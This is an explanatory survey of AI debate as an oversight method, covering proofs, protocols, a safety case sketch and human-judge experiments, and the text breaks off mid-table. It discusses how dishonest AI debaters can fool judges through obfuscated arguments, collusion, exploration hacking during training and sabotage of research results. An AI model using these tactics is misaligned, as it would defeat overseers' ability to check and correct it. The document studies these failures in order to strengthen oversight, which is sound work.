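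The judge cannot see the evidence the debaters haven't shown, but it can sometimes limit how much that evidence could change the odds. If each debater shows their strongest items first, none of their remaining items is stronger than the last one they showed. Suppose 44 items remain and neither debater's last item changed the odds by more than 1%. Then the remaining items together could change the odds by a factor of at most 1.55. If the last items still doubled and halved the odds, as in the supplier example, the judge should ask for more evidence.

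### Questions that defeat the face-value judge

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which feature debate does badly. They call a question *unfair* when one answer takes much longer to prove than the other. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of the payments program work, and they do. The judge starts by giving each part a 50% chance of working, and each debater has three turns. The honest debater shows three working parts, while the other reveals irrelevant facts. Seven parts remain unchecked, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 128.

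This failure depends on the judge ignoring how the evidence was selected. The dishonest debater needed to show only one broken part to win and had three turns to do it. A judge who knew that this debater had examined every part would conclude that none was broken. So even with an opponent in the debate, the judge may still need to interpret what the opponent failed to show.

In an *unstable* debate, the judge's belief can change completely with the last item. Suppose the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd. If each part is as likely to be faulty as not, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen every part. If faults are rare, the judge is confident but changes its mind with each fault it sees. For example, suppose ten parts each have a 1% chance of being faulty, and all ten are. The judge starts with a 9% belief that the number is odd, jumps to 92% when one side reveals a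 fault, and falls to 7% when the other side reveals a second, so it always favors the side that spoke last.

*Distracting* evidence uses up the honest debater's turns. A dishonest debater might truthfully point out that one step in the payments program rounds amounts the wrong way. The honest debater must then use a turn to show that a later step corrects the error. If each explanation takes several turns, the dishonest debater can keep raising new problems until the judge runs out of patience.

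Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate is failing by running it again with the speaking order reversed. In their model, the gap between the two outcomes under perfect play equals the range of optimal answers, and the largest error across the two orders is at least half that gap. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test detects the failure in the question about odd and even faults. But order makes no difference in the example of the ten working parts, or in the case of the 50 documents where the judge was ten doublings from the right answer, so a small difference doesn't show that a debate is working. The test may also miss some effects of order on people, who can give too much weight to the argument they hear first.

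### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

The experiment that inspired feature debate gives some idea of how much an opponent and the speaking order can matter. An honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was an image classifier. Irving and colleagues trained one version of the judge on six random inked pixels per image and another on four, then kept both fixed during the debates. The judge's input was two grids, one showing which pixels had been revealed and the other giving their values. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 possible continuations against the judge, so the debaters played close to their best.

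The table shows how often the honest debater won, depending on whether the liar had to name its digit in advance or could change it during the debate.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Digit named in advance, honest debater first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Digit named in advance, honest debater second | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Digit can change, honest debater first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
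| Digit can change, honest debater second | 68.4% | 81.5% |

With four pixels, debate with named digits raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%, averaged over both orders. That gain was larger than with six pixels. Some of it comes from an easier choice, since the judge compared two digits instead of ten. But the liar also had an advantage, because Irving and colleagues played a separate debate for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of them. When the liar could change its digit, accuracy with four pixels rose only to 59.7%.

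Kovařík and Carey's test gives a sensible result here. When the debaters had to name their digits at the start, the honest debater gained about three points from speaking second. When the liar could change its story, the gain was 14 to 17 points, and the debate was also much less accurate. Making debaters commit to a claim early is easy, and it made a large difference in this experiment.

Irving and colleagues did not train the judge on pixels that debaters had chosen, so the judge could not learn how a liar selects them. They argued that training the judge and debaters together would make a poor test because it would require knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the experiment as an early formulation of the idea. Later researchers used written arguments, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,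 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges benefited from debate but not from hearing a single expert.

### Belief or penalties

When a debate is used for training, the judge decides which answer is right, and its verdict also rewards one of the debaters. The digit judge could do both with one number because the debaters could not show it false pixels. In a debate in words, a debater can support a true answer with a false statement, and the judge has to decide how much to penalize that.

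Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward true and useful statements and punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Abram Demski asked whether any workable instruction to the judge would produce honest debaters.

The most natural instruction is for the judge to vote for the answer they find more probable at the end of the debate. Demski objected that this gives debaters little reason to avoid falsehoods. Suppose that, early in training, the judge catches a debater in a falsehood in 50% of debates where its answer is right and 60% where its answer is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 50 to 60, so catching a falsehood should lower the judge's belief in that answer only from 50% to 45%. Later, when the debaters are more skilled, the figures might be 2% and 40%, in which case the judge's belief should fall from 50% to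 5%. Catching a falsehood is therefore strong evidence against an answer only once debaters have already learned to avoid falsehoods when they are right.

Demski saw a different problem, which arises late in training if one debater answers first. That debater can take the right answer, so the judge learns to trust it and dismiss the other. Nothing then stops the trusted debater from becoming careless.

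His main example is a judge that can add only two numbers and must check the total of a long list. Suppose the list has eight numbers, and one debater claims that they add up to 92, with 50 in the first half and 42 in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, the debater splits it again, and they soon reach a pair that the judge can add. But a judge that votes on its own belief has checked only that pair and has only heard claims about the other six numbers. To accept the total, it must reason that the opponent would have attacked another part of the list if that part had been wrong. The judge needed the same inference for the ten working parts.

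Under a stricter rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood would lose. Demski thought at first that this would work, then noticed that it rewards saying as little as possible. A debater who refuses to split the total never gives the opponent a false subtotal to attack. Treating every unanswered statement as true is no better, because the debater who speaks last could then say anything.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal with Irving, replied with a rule that depends on how much time remains. If no time is left, the judge makes its best guess. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in that time. If the debaters disagree about a statement, they debate that statement alone, and the result decides the whole debate. A debater who justifies its claims beats one who won't, because the judge gives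 little credit to a bare assertion. Christiano said that later versions return to the original question once the disputed statement is settled, while still penalising whoever made the indefensible claim.

Under this rule, the judge assumes that the opponent challenges whatever it can, so the judge doesn't need to estimate how often the opponent does so. Christiano accepted that this assumption is false early in training, but he expected debaters to learn to challenge false justifications because doing so wins debates. He also said it was still an open question how much a judge should infer from a statement that a debater could defend for a given number of steps.

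Other replies suggested ways to keep the simpler rule of voting on belief. One commenter proposed using yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that the judge cannot guess who is right from who answered first. Demski agreed that this would largely address his concern, though he passed on an objection that the best answer to many questions is "it depends". Another suggestion was to hide the order of the answers from the judge, but the debaters might find ways to reveal it.

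Much of the dispute goes away if the judge reports its probability for each answer separately from the debaters' rewards. The judge bases its decision on the probabilities, which a false statement should change only as much as the evidence warrants. It can then deduct a fixed penalty from a debater's reward for every false statement the opponent exposes. This gives a debater with the right answer a reason to avoid false arguments, without requiring the judge to reject a true answer because a debater defended it badly.

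The penalty needs care when an argument combines many weak items. If the supplier's advocate shows that one of the customer's three documents is neutral, the other two still support the claim. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. The penalty also works only if the opponent can find the error. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains, a dishonest debater can sometimes produce an obfuscated argument, which the opponent cannot efficiently refute.

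## What the theory of debate guarantees, and what it assumes

Researchers have proved that a judge with little time can settle very hard questions by listening to two debaters who argue as well as possible. Most of the proofs build on the method in Demski's example of the long list of numbers, in which the debaters keep splitting a disputed claim until the judge can check what is left. The judge accepts everything else because the opponent did not attack it, so the guarantee depends on how well the opponent argues.

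### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the prime numbers below some limit. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob then picks the half he disputes.

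| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks in each round that Alice's figures add up, then checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the error somewhere else, but Bob would have traced it to a single number in the same way. If she had said six and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to pick. Each extra round doubles the range the debaters can cover, so a range of a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

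### How far the method reaches

We can use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to describe which questions a debate like this can settle. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge is limited to polynomial time and the debaters have no computational limit.

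The questions this judge can answer alone form a class called P. If one advocate shows it a solution, it can decide the questions whose solutions it can check, a class called NP. One example is whether a very large sudoku grid can be completed, since a completed grid is easy to check even if it was very hard to complete. With two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. These include whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

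The proof is short. Write H for the judge's final decision about a claim q, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts it, and write x₀, x₁ and so on for the debaters' statements. Alice can always win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on, and the judge accepts at the end. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question can take this form for some polynomial-time H. So Alice has a winning statement at every turn if the claim is true, and Bob does if it is false.

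Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because they don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak judge need not limit a strong system. But the proof also assumes that the debater on the true side can find the winning statement at each turn, even when the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

### What an undisputed step tells the judge

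In the example of the supplier's documents, the judge had to know how many documents the advocate could choose from. The judge of the prime debate doesn't need to know how many arguments Alice could choose from. She may have thousands for seven primes, but each contains a false part, and Bob only needs to point to it.

The judge does need an estimate of Bob. Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps. If her claim is true, all ten are right, and if it is false, exactly one is wrong. Bob disputes one step, and the judge checks it and finds that it is right. The other nine steps remain unchecked. The likelihood ratio in favour of Alice's claim is

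1 ÷ (1 − chance that Bob would have found the wrong step)

| Chance that Bob finds the wrong step | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% (he picks at random) | 1.11 | 53% |
| 0% (he avoids it on purpose) | 1 | 50% |

The PSPACE proof assumes the case in the top row, where one check settles all ten steps. In the bottom row, the same check with the same result does not help the judge. So the judge is still drawing a conclusion from what an advocate did not show, as a buyer does when a seller shows no certificate. The conditions are similar too. Bob must be able to find the objection and prove it to the judge, and he must gain by raising it.

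The first of these conditions fails if the opponent is weak, and the last fails if it colludes. Developers can try to fix both problems by training the opponent more and rewarding it only for winning. But some arguments have flaws that even a capable opponent trying to win cannot find.

### Obfuscated arguments

The AI researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, though neither can find it.

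Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to locate a factor to know which one. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that for numbers this large. If Bob picks a range without a factor, Alice can truthfully defend her claim about it.

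Guessing doesn't help Bob much. If each claim splits into ten parts, the debate runs for six rounds, and only one of the final parts contains an error, Bob would find it by guessing in one debate in a million. Training would then almost never penalise Alice for the false answer.

In this example, Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one means little. Barnes and Christiano doubted that debaters could usually give such an explanation. An expert may distrust an argument because it does not resemble those that have worked on similar problems, and that knowledge is hard to lay out in steps. They reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They also reported that sound arguments for the right answers could look much the same, with many steps that all had to hold.

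The judge therefore sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether it contains an error. Checking a few steps is unlikely to settle this, because almost every step is right even in an obfuscated argument. Bob says there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it, which a dishonest Bob would also say about a sound argument. A judge who always sides with Alice in this situation will accept false claims, and one who always sides with Bob will reject true ones.

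The judge could fall back on the both-sides test to find out how often this AI can build an argument with a flaw that this opponent can't find. Suppose the opponent finds no flaw in Alice's argument for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 53%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument. One kind is short enough for the debaters to search all of it for errors with the computing power available. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Later work on debate has developed both.

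### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice can no longer hide an error in an unwritten part of the argument, and Bob can find any error by checking each step in turn.

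The method is called *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. If an AI drafted a legal contract, for example, people would judge only a fixed number of its sentences, however long the contract was.

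The judge can use *cross-examination*, questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, without reading the written argument. A dishonest debater then can't adjust its account of one step to suit what it has said about another. Barnes and Christiano had already shown that when debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes questions whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

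People often disagree about whether a step is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate in which human judgement is partly random. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its method. Alice leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to 75%.

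This version needs a further assumption, because many small errors in such estimates could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect with a number, K. If the chance of a "yes" from the human raters changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of a final "yes" must change by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², but still not with the length of the argument.

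The number of samples is fixed, but it can be very large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in proofs of this kind, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. So the theorem shows how the number of samples grows, but gives little indication of how many a real debate would need.

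The method applies only to questions for which Alice can write out a full argument that people could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that very capable systems may reach answers for which no such argument of manageable length exists. They also leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions put to them incorrectly.

After training, the debate still runs, but no human takes part. Users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob does not point out a flaw, so the inference from an undisputed step now applies to the entire answer. If Bob has stopped trying, the last row of the table applies.

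### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Writing everything out for a large piece of software would mean documenting every line well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims into parts, but no longer required Bob to find the flaw.

In this protocol, Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until a human can judge what remains. Alice's payoff is the size of Bob's error, counted as a gain if she was right about its direction and as a loss if she was wrong. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.

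Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of its ten parts is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, since each part has a one in ten chance of being the false one. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. The obfuscated argument therefore gains her nothing on average, and Bob can prevent her from gaining by reporting his uncertainty honestly, without finding the error.

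Now suppose that all ten parts are true, Alice knows it, and a dishonest Bob gives the same figures. Alice can say that 90% is too low for any part and gain 0.1 every time. Bob has lied about the whole claim by 100 percentage points, but he is penalized for only ten because he spread the lie over ten parts. If he can do this again at each round, Alice's gain from being right becomes too small to train on.

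The protocol makes the stakes grow from round to round, so that catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. It also requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the following always holds:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

Smaller values of ρ are better. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, so if each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong half the time. If the claim is instead that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That gives a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would be wrong at most 20% of the time.

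Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this protocol. First, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to all the parts and has a stable way of splitting the claim. Second, for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who, using computing power comparable to hers, keeps her from profiting on average. The second result holds even when her argument is fragile, so fragility doesn't help a false claim. But a true claim loses if Alice can support it only with a fragile argument. Mathematical proofs are often fragile because one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument to proof-checking software.

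Training also becomes more practical. With ten parts per split and six rounds, guessing found the flaw once in a million debates. If ρ is 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4⁶ debates, or about 4,000.

The guarantee has several weak points. Bob's computing needs grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so "comparable" is accurate only when Alice splits her claims into very few parts. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. And it requires Alice to settle on a strategy first and Bob to then adapt to it.

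The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not how to obtain him in practice. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody could do on a hard question because the debate is supposed to find those answers. Ordinary training would have to find him instead. The definitions are also easy to get wrong. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that had made the main theorem false.

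### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out a protocol that covers the same stable arguments with a simpler rule and a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob then shows that the argument is too fragile, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how the parts combine, and the debate continues on that part.

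Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 do not support her. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a bad one at least about 26% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support her, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time, so Bob can reject that argument as too fragile.

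Each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false part, so a debate with d rounds has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim the first time she does. After 191 debates, the judge has at least a 95% chance of having rejected a false claim. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom would take about 970,000 judgements.

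This holds for each question, not just on average, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which parts of the argument are false, only how it fits together. Because his checks are random, the likelihood ratio is about 20 if Alice survives all 191 debates, and the judge doesn't have to guess how good Bob is at finding errors. The judge does have to be sure that Bob picks at random, but a computer could make the draw for him.

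The drawback is that the protocol doesn't use anything Bob knows about where the error lies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and cannot look inside them. In the example, a judge who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements, about a third as many as the protocol uses.

The same restriction is why these protocols need an opponent. When a question has an exact mathematical definition, a single advocate can prove the answer to any question in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge who asks random questions. That result fails when the answer depends on human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-advocate proofs to some questions of this kind. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, either the answer must stay the same when a small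 fraction of the human judgements are wrong, or the judgements must follow a simple algebraic pattern.

All of this assumes that the human judgement at the end is correct. If people wrongly reject even 1% of true statements, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 debates, so the judge would have to count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first one. The judge would also need far more debates to distinguish an honest Alice, who loses about one debate in 100, from a dishonest one who might lose only slightly more than one in 64.

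### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

The debaters in these proofs already know, or can predict, how the judge will respond, but real models have to learn this during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that learning problem. In each round of its model, a question arrives, one debater proposes an answer, and the two exchange arguments. They then hear the judge's verdict but never see the correct answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the first debater proposes before it learns to get them right.

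Competition can keep debaters from learning what the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters who try to beat each other never learn this, while debaters who cooperate to find out learn it after only a fixed number of mistakes. The competing debaters fail because they pick the arguments most likely to persuade the judge rather than those whose verdicts would be most informative.

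Their other main result is that a judge's wrong verdicts in debate can cause many more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. When learning from labelled examples, a learner who receives k wrong labels can keep its mistakes to about k, plus some smaller terms. In debate, for any number d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, occasional errors by the judge could therefore cause many times as many errors by the debater, and more training might not lower the debater's error rate.

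The researchers built these worst cases to prove a point, and typical problems may be much easier. But Lechner and colleagues also think that an AI's main advantage over people is likely to be what it has learned about the world, since no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest PSPACE problems efficiently. If so, the earlier theorems about unlimited computing power don't address the main advantage an AI would have.

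### What else would have to be true

A proof about a game doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what would have to be added. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In a forum summary, the institute lists the main additions as good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the models have not held back during training.

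The imagined system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, returns something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. To call this safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
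2. When the debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small once the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many wrong answers.

The theorems mainly concern the second claim and support only part of it. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to an imaginary process, far too large to run, that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human about each one. A good protocol gives nearly the same answers as that process, but someone still has to show that the process itself finds the truth.

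Debate might fail even with perfect debaters. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be right even if no step-by-step argument supports it. A false claim might also pass if a debater used one word in two senses in different parts of the argument, because the human sees only the last part. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch relies on, cannot. The sketch also leaves a blank where it needs evidence that real research questions are stable enough.

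The human answers also have to be good. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, and worry more about systematic ones, such as shared biases. Lechner and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because it allows errors to fall on the debates where they do the most damage, but it does suggest that developers should test the assumption. Most verdicts would come from a model trained to imitate human judges, and that model might misrepresent what people would say, possibly in collusion with the system it judges. Developers could test the human judges on debates in mathematics, where the answers are known, though people who judge those well may judge other subjects badly.

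The first claim requires the judge to trust the opponent. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might, for example, never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The judge would then conclude that the undisputed step was sound. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their proposals is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking. A large fall would mean that Bob had been missing objections he was capable of learning.

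The sketch relies on low stakes to support its last two claims. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that a few such errors still could not cause a disaster before the next round of training. The final research paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues accept that this check may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes the more general point that a correct verdict does not determine what else the debaters' choice of arguments conveys to the judge.

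Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques, though they expect better techniques to help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different objection, that alignment safety cases depart from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system. Developers who followed the engineers' practice would record, from early in training, how often the opponent misses a planted flaw. A judge needs that rate to interpret an undisputed step.

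## Testing human judges on questions with known answers

The proofs about debate assume that the person who settles the last disputed step gets it right. Researchers can check how well people judge by giving them questions whose answers the researchers already know. Most of these tests compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The result depends heavily on how often that answer is the true one.

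### The test procedure

A typical test has five steps:

1. Choose questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot, each with a plausible wrong answer.
2. Give each advocate a side, at random or by letting it choose, and record how often it has the right one.
3. Ask the judge how probable each answer is before anybody argues.
4. Let the advocates argue, then ask the judge again.
5. Score how often the judge picked the right answer and, separately, how well the judge's confidence matched that record.

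The experimenter needs the judge's probability from before the debate because a judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate may have been right 70% of the time before it. The experimenter can also use the same questions to train a judge, as *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes.

Accuracy and confidence need separate scores because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. A judge is *calibrated* if the answers it calls 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Suppose two judges each answer 70% of questions correctly, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other always claims to be 95% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The first judge scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that somebody with no information would get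 by answering 50% every time.

Measuring calibration should also reveal when judges fail to allow for how the evidence was selected, as it did for the judge who took three documents picked from 50 at face value.

### How often the consultant is right

In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always has the true answer, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that somebody is arguing for a given answer. In consultancy, the judge can learn from which answer the consultant argues for if consultants argue for the truth more often than not.

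The AI in the both-sides test produced a highly rated case for 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. The table shows how the share of consultants on the true side affects what a judge who knows these figures should believe and how often that judge could be right.

| Consultants on the true side | Belief after a highly rated case | Belief after a weaker case | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
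| 50% | 56% | 25% | 60% |
| 75% | 79% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 75% | 90% |

The AI argues equally well in every row. But once three-quarters of consultants are right, the judge can do no better than accept whatever the consultant says, so the accuracy score measures how often consultants are right instead of how well the judge evaluates their arguments. If debate on the same questions gave 80% accuracy, it would beat consultancy by 20 percentage points in the top row and lose by 10 in the bottom row.

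An even split is therefore the better test of what a judge learns from the arguments. A company deciding whether to use debate in place of an ordinary assistant would want the assistant's real share. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting accuracy separately for consultants who are right and consultants who are wrong, since

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

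where *s* is the share who are right. Readers can then put in their own value of *s*. This assumes that judges would behave the same way at a different share, which they might not if somebody told them about the change. Judges also need to know the share during the test. People who are used to helpful assistants may otherwise assume that the consultant is usually right.

### Debates about hidden stories

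In a 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues were the first to find a clear benefit from debate on a realistic task. Earlier experiments on questions from the same collection had shown no significant benefit. Judges in those experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds, and each debater could reply at most once.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges saw only the quotations that the debaters chose, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the session. The researchers recruited 19 people to argue and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Before each session, the judges gave either answer a probability close to 50% on almost every question, so they had little basis for a decision except the arguments.

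A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, so a judge who gave it 90% lost 0.15 points and one who gave it 10% lost 3.32. This rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence, because a judge who is 80% sure expects to lose 0.72 points by saying 80% and 1.34 by saying 99%. Judges also lost 0.05 points for each extra round, which discouraged them from prolonging the session until they had seen all of the story.

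Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4 argued and people still judged. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

| | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
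| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The comparison was also not fully randomised. Debates ran from February to August 2023, but Michael and colleagues developed consultancy only in June, and the debaters changed over those months.

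Judges did worse in human consultancies than in debates, although they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because nobody had a reason to trust their claims, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. About half of the wrong verdicts in these sessions came from consultants obscuring the key evidence. A few judges extracted it by careful questioning, but they had to guess what to ask for.

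In 46% of the 24 or so wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A quarter came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and more patient judges to remove many of these errors, while better consultants would hide evidence more effectively. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the experiment doesn't show which side would gain more.

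GPT-4 was comparatively bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognize. This explains why consultancy with GPT-4 seemed to work as well as debate. Relying on that weakness now would be a mistake, because the 2026 models in the conspiracy experiments could argue persuasively for theories that were probably false.

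The formula above shows how much consultancy's accuracy depends on the even split between honest and dishonest consultants. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74% overall, so they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Consultancy would match debate's 84% if about 86% of consultants were honest, assuming the judges behaved the same way.

### Judges who already hold a view

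Judges don't have strong opinions about a science fiction story they haven't read, but many people do about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with such opinions on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and picked 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

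GPT-4o played either the consultant or both debaters over three rounds, and had both reliable and unreliable sources to cite. The judges could ask questions but could not open the sources. They completed 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

| | Right before | Right after consultancy | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
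| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
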